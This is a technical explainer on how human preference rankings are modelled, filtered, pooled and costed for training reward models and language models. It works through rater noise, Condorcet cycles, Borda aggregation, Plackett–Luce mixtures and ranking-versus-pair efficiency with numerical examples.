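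Position has a clearer effect on scores. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored the same five items, with two people assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The average scores of good and bad items were closer together when the items came early in the sequence than when they came late. The researchers suggest that people hold back extreme scores at first because they expect more extreme items to follow. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. Someone ranking a list can go back and move an earlier response, which should reduce such effects if they do it.

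Mistakes in the middle of a list can look like fatigue even when the rater takes equal care at every step. Suppose a Plackett–Luce rater ranks responses A, B and C, whose worths are 4, 2 and 1. The rater puts A first 57 per cent of the time and C last 61 per cent of the time, but puts B in the middle only 43 per cent of the time, because B can move both up and down. To detect fatigue, a developer would have to compare how raters order the same pair of responses when it appears high and low on different lists, or early and late in a working day.

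### Random slips shrink the gaps

Suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model but presses the wrong button one time in ten. If p is the probability that the rater means to choose A, the developer sees A win with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

This lowers A's win rate against B from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, and against C from 80 to 74 per cent. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs gives A, B and C worths of about 2.9, 1.7 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. The language model in the earlier examples would write A 52 per cent of the time instead of 57.

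A rater who submits a random ranking one time in five causes the same damage, because the pair rates are the same. Fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings doesn't help, since it also gives worths of about 2.9, 1.7 and 1.

Slips distort obvious comparisons the most. If A is a good answer and D is nonsense, with true odds of 999 to 1, a slip rate of one in ten reduces the odds to about 9 to 1. At that slip rate, more data cannot raise the fitted odds for any single pair above 9 to 1, a reward gap of 2.2. Slips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, whereas extra Gumbel noise would shrink all gaps by the same factor, which a developer could undo by adjusting β.

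A systematic bias changes the rewards themselves. Suppose that raters favour whichever response appears second, as if its worth were 1.5 times as high. If A always appears second, its odds of beating B rise from 2 to 3, and more data only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Randomising the order largely removes the bias. A then beats B 75 per cent of the time when it comes second and 57 per cent when it comes first, for an average of 66 per cent, or odds of about 1.95.

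Randomising the order can't remove a bias towards a feature of the text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that length can bias human preferences. If B is the longest response and raters overrate its worth by a factor of 1.5, the fitted worths become 4, 3 and 1. If they more than double it, B overtakes A. Raters with this bias may still repeat their rankings, rank transitively and agree fully with each other, so none of those checks would reveal it. The developer has to vary length while keeping quality constant, or include length in the model.

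### Repeat checks and reliability weights

The cheapest way to measure consistency is to show raters a few items twice. If they give the same verdict on 70 per cent of repeats, 100 repeats across a whole project measure that rate to within about 9 percentage points. For one rater, 20 repeats measure it only to within about 20 points, which is too imprecise for ranking individual raters. Obvious pairs are better than close ones for measuring slips, because even a careful rater may well change their mind about a close pair. A rater who slips one time in ten will give the same verdict on an obvious pair both times in 82 per cent of cases.

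Developers can also estimate raters' reliability from pairs that several of them have judged. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, assume that each pair has a true order, which a model predicts from the items' features, and that each annotator reverses it with their own "probability of flipping". Their algorithm estimates the true order of each pair from the model and the annotators' votes, re-estimates the model and the flipping probabilities from those orders, and repeats.

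Suppose three raters have flipping probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The first prefers A, the other two prefer B, and the model gives A and B equal chances of being better. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if A is truly better and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if B is. The probability that A is truly better is then 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 72 per cent, although B won the vote.

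With a single flipping probability, a rater is equally likely to get any pair wrong. In the Thurstone model for mixed groups of raters, a rater with low accuracy errs mostly on close pairs. This seems more realistic for honest mistakes, while flipping fits inattention better. Gupta and Narayanan also describe a version in which the flipping probability varies from pair to pair, which may matter for position bias. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), whose tasks included comparing photographs, found that annotators were more likely to favour one side when the two items were nearly equal. Correcting for the biased annotators brought a ranking of faces by age closer to the true order.

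The weakness of all such weights is that they assume a single true order. A rater who prefers brief answers when most raters prefer detailed ones could repeat every judgement perfectly and still receive a flipping probability of 0.9. The algorithm would then count each of that rater's votes for A as strong evidence for B. Repeat checks can distinguish this rater from a careless one, whose answers change when the question is repeated.

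### Filtering

Other developers delete doubtful judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 40 million pairs and kept 26 million to train the family of reward models that Tang and Feng later used to rank responses. People checked a small part of the data, and language models judged more of it after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. For most of the rest, the team kept labels that agreed with reward models or language-model judges.

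Filtering helped a great deal. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding filtered pairs did. Putting the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the average benchmark score of the final 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them should have made no difference, so many of them must have been wrong by the standards of the benchmarks.

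However, this is weak evidence about careless people, because the tens of millions of pairs that went through automatic filtering had labels from other sources, mostly machines. All the pairs with human labels went into the first stage, which produced about 1 million pairs in total. A smaller experiment is more informative about people. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their checking raised the average score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. When they also had search engines, AI assistants and guidelines for each pair, it raised the score by 3.2 points. Giving raters better guidance and tools can therefore improve the data without discarding anyone's opinion.

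Filtering by agreement also distorts the reward gaps, but it widens them, while random slips narrow them. If raters prefer A to B two times in three and the filter removes half of the verdicts for B, the odds in favor of A rise from 2:1 to 4:1. If it removes all of them, nothing in the remaining data limits the gap, and training pushes the two rewards apart indefinitely.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of outputs, and found that preferences diverged in about 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. A filter that treated all of these pairs as errors would discard many cases in which users want different things.

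Filtering raters by their own consistency avoids penalising them merely for disagreeing with others, but it can still skew the results. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the link may come from the scale, though, since someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

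Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting a certain type of person. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers drop or downweight answers from people who have no opinion, rewrite questions that people misunderstand, and keep stable disagreements. They leave open whether such filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

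## What happens when rankings by different people are pooled?

When raters disagree, pooling their rankings can produce majority preferences that form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

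A single reward model fitted to these rankings gives A, B and C the same reward. Each response wins three of its six comparisons and comes first, second and last once each, so both the pair loss and the Plackett–Luce loss are lowest when the rewards are equal. The model predicts that A beats B half the time, although two thirds of the raters prefer A to B. Raters who ranked at random would produce the same rewards.

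Unequal groups can produce a cycle too. If 40 per cent of raters rank A, B, C, 35 per cent rank B, C, A and 25 per cent rank C, A, B, then 65 per cent put A above B, 75 per cent put B above C and 60 per cent put C above A. Training on all the pairs gives worths of about 1.3 for A, 1.4 for B and 1 for C. B gets the highest reward, even though 65 per cent of raters prefer A to B.

### When can one reward match every majority?

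Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without a cycle, and leaving ties aside, the majority preferences form a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order agree with all of them. The theorem guarantees only that such rewards exist, and training may produce different ones.

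The researchers also prove that, for any fixed number of raters that is three or more, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. In their model, raters build a ranking much as they do in the Plackett–Luce model, though the researchers say the two should not be confused.

Cycles become common in large sets of responses because there are many trios that could form one. If three raters rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. If all three raters follow Plackett–Luce with worths of 4, 2 and 1, this happens 2.5 per cent of the time. Among 300 responses made up of 100 trios with these worths, the chance that at least one of those trios forms a cycle is 92 per cent.

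Even so, a cycle may not affect most prompts. When raters share the same worths, adding raters makes cycles rarer, so a cycle becomes likely only with many more responses. A cycle among 300 responses may also involve only texts that the language model would hardly ever write.

Liu and his co-authors also study how often there is a majority winner, a response that most raters prefer to each of the others. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

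### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data leave out something that affects the raters' answers, such as who the rater is, preference training combines their preferences by the Borda count. This voting rule gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another response, then orders the responses by their total points.

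When the pair loss is at its minimum, its gradient with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for a response equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. In a Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the rewards and the Borda scores put the responses in the same order.

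*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the conditions for DPO. The data must be unlimited, and the responses in each pair must come from the same distribution.

The Borda winner need not be the majority winner. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always rank A, B, C and 40 per cent always rank B, C, A. B wins the Borda count, even though a majority ranks A first.

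| Response | Raters who put it first | Borda score | Fitted worth, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| C | 0% | 0.20 | 1 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, yet B gets the highest reward because everyone puts it above C. With β equal to 1, a language model that initially wrote the three responses equally often would end up writing B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. Since 40 per cent of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, some developers would be happy with this result, though few of them chose the Borda count deliberately.

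The result also depends on which other responses are in the data. If raters compare only A and B, A gets the higher reward, but B overtakes it once a third response, C, appears more than half as often as each of them. In an example from Shirali and his co-authors with two equally common types of user, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. More data will not fix this, because the Borda score itself changes with the mix of responses.

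Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent who rank A, B, C falsely report A, C, B, B's Borda score falls to 0.40 and A wins.

### Strong and weak preferences

A developer may want the response with the highest average reward across people. Shirali and colleagues argue that this is the natural target when one model must serve everyone. Choices determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change how responses rank by average reward, but it can change which response is best under some other targets, such as raising the reward of the worst-off group.

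Averaging rewards across raters assumes that their rewards are comparable. But each rater's rewards are measured relative to the noise in their own choices, so a rater who chooses more consistently has larger reward gaps and more influence on the average, even if they don't care more about the outcome.

In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, with rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short. Another third have the reverse preference, and the rest slightly prefer medium summaries, with rewards of 1 for medium and 0 for the other two. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so DPO gives them the highest reward.

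The margin is tiny. With β equal to 1 and equal starting probabilities, DPO would produce each length about a third of the time. Maximising the average reward, with the usual penalty, would give 37 per cent long, 37 per cent short and 26 per cent medium. Pooling here mainly hides how strongly people feel.

This happens because win probabilities level off as the reward gap grows. A person with a reward gap of 4 chooses the better response 98 per cent of the time, and doubling the gap adds less than 2 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* describes a related problem, that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

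A similar effect appeared in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people, which the researchers selected as an illustration. Respondents said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer had the highest Borda count, although each of three political groups ranked it only second or third. The fourth had the highest average reward. The survey didn't measure rewards directly, so this comparison depends on the choice model used to estimate them.

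Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to learn the average reward. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, a developer can partly correct the DPO loss. If every type of user judges every pair, one loss can learn the right model, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Researchers have proved that no such direct loss can use the remaining pairs, and they suggest training separate reward models instead.

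### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

In this model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))), where s measures how sharply people distinguish responses. If each person makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population.

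An example shows where that factor comes from. Suppose s is 10. Ten per cent of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 90 per cent get 0 from A and 0.022 from B. Nearly everyone in the small group picks A, and 56 per cent of the large group pick B, so the two responses win equally often. But the average utility of A is 0.10 and that of B is 0.02, a ratio of five. If the large group liked B slightly more, B would win most comparisons and a method that followed the majority would choose it.

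| Method | No limit on changing the language model | Must stay close to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |

Nash learning trains the model against competing responses instead of a reward, and its distortion is as low as any method can guarantee. For RLHF and DPO, distortion has no upper limit if the developer can let the choice of one response in a pair depend on the other. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much utility an ordinary group of raters would lose.

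The s/2 bound still applies to all of these methods when each person gives several comparisons, for instance as a ranking. This is because the methods use only how often each response beats each other response, and ignore which comparisons came from the same person.

### What anonymous comparisons hide

When raters split two to one, each rater's choice may vary by chance, or the raters may consistently disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility: some raters have no preference, but the form requires them to choose. They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, whichever explanation is true.

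A developer can separate chance from lasting disagreement by asking the same people twice. If every rater chooses output A over output B at random two times in three, two different raters disagree 44 per cent of the time, and one rater's two answers differ just as often. If two thirds of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, different raters still disagree 44 per cent of the time, but nobody changes their own answer. Lasting disagreement is therefore measured by how much more often different raters disagree than the same rater changes answer. To find out how many people have no preference, the developer has to let them abstain.

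The researchers tested this only on simulated data built from their proofs. Like any repeat test, the method is also less reliable if people remember their first answers.

A ranking connects several judgements by one person, so it can reveal differences that anonymous pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of a population ranks three outputs A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them. One ranking from each person can, because B is always in the middle in the first population and A is always in the middle in the second.

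According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise preferences can't identify the mix of rater types, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting judgements of three responses for this reason. However, three responses are not always enough to identify the mix.

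### How long must the rankings be?

A Plackett–Luce mixture assumes that raters belong to a few types, each with its own worths. The probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities under each type, weighted by the types' shares of the population. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses, meaning that two different mixtures can give every ranking the same probability.

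Their proof can be used to construct such a pair of mixtures for three responses:

| Population | Share of raters | Worths of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| First | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |
| Second | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
| Second | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |

Both populations rank A first 52 per cent of the time, second 29 per cent and last 19 per cent. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings is as frequent in one population as in the other. In the first population every rater likes A best on average, while in the second a fifth of raters like it least. Rankings of these three responses therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected.

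Two types are always identifiable from four or more responses. For six or more, there is a weaker guarantee called generic identifiability, which means that any ambiguous cases are so rare that a developer is unlikely to meet one. This guarantee covers up to two types with six responses, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten.

Zhao and his co-authors point out that an earlier study of an Irish election fitted four blocs of voters to rankings of five candidates. Identifying four blocs requires rankings of at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. A developer who finds "types of user" in short rankings should be cautious for the same reason.

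These limits apply to repeated rankings of one fixed list. A reward model is trained on many prompts, and if a rater's type affects all their judgements in related ways, rankings of one list may resolve ambiguities left by rankings of another. That may be why rankings of three outputs can still help identify rater types, but this depends on the reward model capturing those relationships correctly.

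### Fitting a mixture step by step

Nobody tells the developer which type produced each ranking, so the types and their rewards have to be estimated together. The usual method is expectation–maximization:

1. Guess the share of each type and the worths for each type.
2. For each ranking, calculate the probability that it came from each type.
3. Set each type's new share to the average of those probabilities.
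4. Refit each type's rewards on all the rankings, weighting each ranking by its probability of belonging to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results stop changing.

Suppose 60 raters rank three outputs A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A. The fit starts with two equally common types of rater, one with worths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other with worths of 1, 2 and 4. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.381 under the first type and 0.048 under the second, so a rater who gives it belongs to the first type with probability 8/9. For a rater who gives C, B, A, that probability is 1/9. The first type's share therefore rises from 50 to 58 per cent. Its refitted worths move further apart because A, B, C now has twelve times the weight of C, B, A in its data. With further rounds, the two types separate more and their shares approach 60 and 40 per cent.

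A single comparison is much less informative. If a rater had said only that A was better than B, the probability of the first type would have been 2/3 instead of 8/9.

If the starting guess gives both types the same worths, they receive the same updates and never separate. Different starting guesses can also lead to different answers, so it helps to try several.

### MoPLEx

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. Each type has its own small set of added weights on a shared base model, and the DPO log-ratio serves as the reward. The base model writes extra responses to lengthen the lists, and the method places these below the ranked responses without ordering the extras among themselves. Calculating every reward would take a lot of computation, so the program calculates a few exactly and estimates the others from their slopes.

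The experiments used two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the types were four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, for ranking four responses. In Persona, they were 12 profiles that combined age, sex and race, and each ranking compared two responses. Clustering accuracy is the percentage of rankings matched to the correct type, and ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs whose order was predicted correctly.

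| Method | UltraFeedback, clustering | UltraFeedback, ranking | Persona, clustering | Persona, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | – | 58.2 | – | 57.7 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, mixture of pair models | 27.2 | 60.6 | 18.4 | 49.8 |
| EM-DPO, mixture of pair models | 26.9 | 59.3 | 18.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 43.7 per cent in clustering, the same number as the percentage-point gap between MoPLEx and MaxMin-RLHF on UltraFeedback.

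On UltraFeedback, replacing the mixture with a single Plackett–Luce model lowered ranking accuracy from 75.0 to 65.5 per cent. Keeping the mixture but splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it only to 71.6 per cent. That is still far above the other mixtures, so the Plackett–Luce likelihood accounts for less than half of the lead over them.

Leaving out the generated responses lowered accuracy to 70.7 per cent, so they seem to help, but they probably don't solve the identifiability problem. The accompanying theorem covers rankings in which any response, including a generated one, can take the top places. But in training, the method always ranks the generated responses last without asking a rater, so they add no information about what raters prefer.

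The Persona clustering result is also hard to interpret. A choice between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so on its own it can identify one of 12 equally common profiles at most one time in six. An accuracy of 57.1 per cent must come partly from differences in the prompts or responses that go with each profile, or from some profiles being much more common than others. The other result used four scoring criteria rather than four groups of people, so neither result shows how well the method would find unknown types among ordinary raters.

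### Merging the rankings before training

If several people have ranked the same responses, a developer can merge their rankings into one and train on the result. There are many ways of doing this, and they can disagree. Take the earlier population, in which 65 per cent put A above B, 75 per cent put B above C and 60 per cent put C above A:

- The Borda count orders the responses by average win rate: 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. The merged ranking is B, A, C.
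- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. This is A, B, C, which also makes it the best-fitting central ranking in a Mallows model with the Kendall distance.
- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts B over C and then A over B, but skips C over A, which also gives A, B, C.

Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs always put a majority winner first if there is one, but the Borda count doesn't always do so, as the example with 60 and 40 per cent showed.

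Merging makes the choice of voting rule explicit, but it discards the size of each majority. A preference held by 65 per cent of raters looks the same as a unanimous one, and training on the merged ranking alone can make the gap between the outputs' rewards grow without limit. A developer can avoid this by keeping the percentages and using them as weights. Merging also requires several rankings for each prompt, which leaves less money for new prompts.

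### Preference models that allow cycles

Another option is to give each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. The General Preference Model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, calculates a preference score from two responses' lists. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score is a constant times the sine of the angle from one point to the other. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart and the constant is 0.8, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, which fits the original cycle exactly.

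A circle can't represent a fourth response, D, that beats all three, because a point on it only beats the points in the half-circle ahead. More dimensions allow some such cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. Their own model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A, B)

A high reward for D lets it beat every response in the cycle. The network still processes each response only once. Some earlier models process responses in pairs, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of responses.

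With a small base model, Gemma-2B-it, the combined model improved on the simpler ones by only 1.23 per cent on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The researchers highlight that it handles ties better, but this doesn't show that the training data contain many cycles.

With no single reward to maximise, training needs a different target. Nash learning treats training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose response raters would prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, no other way of choosing responses would win more than half the time against the trained model. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. For the groups of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, it is to write A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. C has the lowest Borda score but appears more often than B because it beats A.

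Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium of Nash learning mixes several responses exactly when there is no majority winner. It therefore protects minorities only when the majorities conflict with one another. If 60 per cent of raters rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A, the trained model always produces A, which the 40 per cent rank last. A model that fully maximised the fitted reward would always produce B.

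## Are rankings worth collecting, and how long should they be?

Developers pay for raters' time, so a ranking should be compared with the separate pairs that the same person could judge in the same time. When responses are a few hundred words long, rankings of four or five responses probably give a reward model more information per hour of rating than pairs do, and longer lists add little. The advantage depends on how much rereading a list requires and on whether one person's judgments within a list count as separate evidence.

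### What takes up a rater's time

When the texts are long, reading takes most of the time. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people judging the relevance of web pages decided fastest when they had to pick the better of two pages, with no ties allowed. But reading a page took more than 20 seconds on average, so grading one page was still quicker overall than comparing two.

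The time per judgement varies widely. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judging helpfulness and harmlessness averaged 56 to 57 seconds per item, excluding idle pauses.

When items are very short, people spend most of their time deciding rather than reading. Participants in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) answered about 15 pairwise questions about jobs in a minute, but only 8 to 10 questions that asked for a ranking or a grouping. They still liked ranking best, though a one-minute test is too short to measure fatigue. *Beyond Labels* (2026) asked people either to pick the most positive word in a set or to rank the whole set, and each extra word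 added much more time to ranking than to picking. Ranking may also be harder to do attentively. Everyone answered both kinds of question, but 83 people passed the attention checks for picking and only 63 passed those for ranking.

Data on how long people take to rank several chatbot answers are hard to find. The closest research is about exams. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* compares rank ordering with pairwise judgement of essays, including the time each takes.

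### An hour of ranking against an hour of comparing

Without direct measurements, we have to assume some figures. Suppose a prompt has 80 words, each response has 240, and the rater reads 240 words a minute. The prompt then takes 20 seconds to read and each response takes 60. Suppose also that each decision between two responses takes 15 seconds, and that the rater sorts efficiently, needing five decisions to rank four responses and 19 to rank nine. Judging one pair takes 155 seconds, and ranking four responses takes 335.

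If the responses are equally good and the rater follows Plackett–Luce, a ranking of four is worth 3.8 independent comparisons and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3. The table converts these values into evidence per hour. The last column adds 30 seconds of rereading to every decision within a list.

| Responses ranked | Minutes per task | Prompts per hour | Comparisons' worth per hour | The same, with rereading |
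|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 15 | 34 | 25 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 11 | 41 | 28 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8 | 46 | 31 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 6 | 50 | 31 |
| 9 | 14.1 | 4 | 53 | 31 |

Rankings of four are worth about 1.8 times as much per hour as pairs, and rankings of nine about 2.3 times as much. Counting all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine would give a factor of 6.6. If annotators reread responses, the advantage of any list shrinks to a third or less. It disappears for lists of four if each decision takes 67 seconds, long enough to reread most of a response.

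When responses are short, comparing pairs is a better use of people's time than ranking. If reading took no time, ranking four responses would take as long as five separate comparisons but be worth only 3.8 of them.

Asking only for the best of four responses is a poor use of a paid rater's time. The choice takes 305 seconds and is worth 1.5 comparisons. Because the rater has already read the responses, completing the ranking takes only another 30 seconds, and it more than doubles the value. An experiment in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) also favors rankings. In a driving task and a spacecraft-landing task, learning from rankings of three options worked as well as learning from preferences among five. Best-only choices still make sense when users supply them for free.

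The table counts every comparison equally, even when many come from the same prompt. But a reward model has to work on new prompts, and an hour of ranking nine responses at a time covers only four prompts, compared with 23 for pairs. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem by dividing the value of n related answers by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1 for comparisons from the same prompt, lists of four are best, giving the equivalent of 32 independent comparisons per hour. Lists of nine fall to 25, hardly better than pairs. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but any such correlation reduces the value of long lists most.

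### One opinion counted several times

These calculations also assume that a rater's errors are independent in the way the Plackett–Luce model describes. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) relies on the fact that, under this model, pairs from the same ranking give independent results if they have no response in common. One ranking of K responses therefore supplies K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down.

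Their algorithm learns how good a behaviour is by comparing it many times with a fixed reference. Under Plackett–Luce, it can put several copies of both on one list and get their comparisons at once, which reduces the number of questions by a factor roughly proportional to K.

Suppose a list contains four copies of response A, which has a worth of 4, and four copies of response B, which has a worth of 2. The model predicts four separate verdicts, each favouring A with probability 2/3. All four should favour A 20 per cent of the time, and they should disagree 79 per cent of the time. A person who can't tell the copies apart has one opinion about A and B, so any mixture of verdicts would be arbitrary. If the person ranks all the copies of A above all the copies of B, a developer who counts this as four votes will report error bars half as wide as they should be.

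Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gain "might be an artifact of the PL model", since nobody would judge the copies independently. Developers don't usually put exact copies on a list, but responses that share features cause a milder version of this problem. If two responses use bullet points and two use paragraphs, a rater who likes bullet points that day may rank both bulleted responses on top. The ranking then appears to contain several independent judgments, although most of it reflects one opinion about formatting. Collecting separate pairs on different prompts from different raters reduces this risk.

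Even if the K/2 comparisons are independent, collecting them through a ranking doesn't save a rater much time. Ranking four responses requires the same reading as judging two separate pairs, apart from the second prompt. In the example above, two pairs take 310 seconds and a ranking of four takes 335. The theorem is about the number of questions, not the time they take to answer. Rankings are more time-efficient than pairs only because the overlapping comparisons add information, and shared opinions reduce that information too.

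### Lists ranked by a machine

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests rankings without human fatigue by using a model as the ranker. GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers trained one reward model on these rankings with Plackett–Luce and another by splitting the rankings into all their pairs. They also trained on separate pairs. Every method received four labels per round of training, and each result is the average of five runs.

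| Training data and loss | Drawer opened (%) | Door closed (%) | Button pressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Lists of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Lists of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Lists of 3, all pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Lists of 4, all pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Lists of 5, all pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Separate pairs, analysed before judging | 92 | 39 | 28 |

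The researchers emphasise that on each task at least one list length competes with or beats the other methods. That gives Plackett–Luce three attempts per task, one for each list length. Across all lengths and tasks, the average success rate is 52 per cent for Plackett–Luce, 54 per cent for splitting lists into all pairs, and 55 per cent for separate pairs. The lists did no better even though the model saw 12 to 20 pictures per round with lists and only eight with separate pairs.

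The individual results are very noisy, with standard errors of up to 22 points. The only notable difference between the two losses is on the button task with lists of five (p = 0.045), and correcting for the nine comparisons raises that p-value to 0.405. The researchers still cite this difference as tentative support for keeping the whole ranking, which seems to overstate the evidence.

On the drawer task, success fell to 49 per cent with Plackett–Luce and 55 per cent with all pairs when each round used a single ranking of three. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to near-perfect success. A single ranking needs an eighth as many model calls as the best pairwise method, but that method reached 92 per cent.

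A study in which a model ranked pictures shows that longer lists don't automatically produce better rewards, even when the rater doesn't get tired. The study can't establish how well people rank texts.

### How many responses can a person rank?

Advice to show people no more than about seven options appears to go back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. *The quality of priority ratios estimation* (2017) cites it for the claim that people can't deal accurately with more than about seven things at once, give or take two, because short-term memory and perception are limited. *SAVOIAS* (2018) likewise says that most people can evaluate only five to nine options at a time, but it uses this to justify comparing images in pairs and doesn't test the limit.

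This is weak evidence for a limit of seven on rankings of texts, because a rater can look back at responses on a screen instead of holding them all in memory. A long list is more likely to take extra time to rank, as in the last column of the earlier table, than to become impossible to rank at the eighth response.

Evaluations of sound and video allow longer lists. According to *HEMVIP* (2021), the MUSHRA standard for audio recommends at most 12 recordings on a page. In the HEMVIP test, people scored eight videos side by side, and most found the task repetitive. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that larger sets of choices contain more information but cause fatigue, and suggests adapting their size to the person and the model.

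Diminishing returns are a better reason than Miller's number to keep lists of long responses short. In the example, going from five to nine responses raises the value of an hour by only 14 per cent, even without fatigue or rereading. Tang and Feng also found no clear benefit, when training language models, from ordering more than the best two of five responses.

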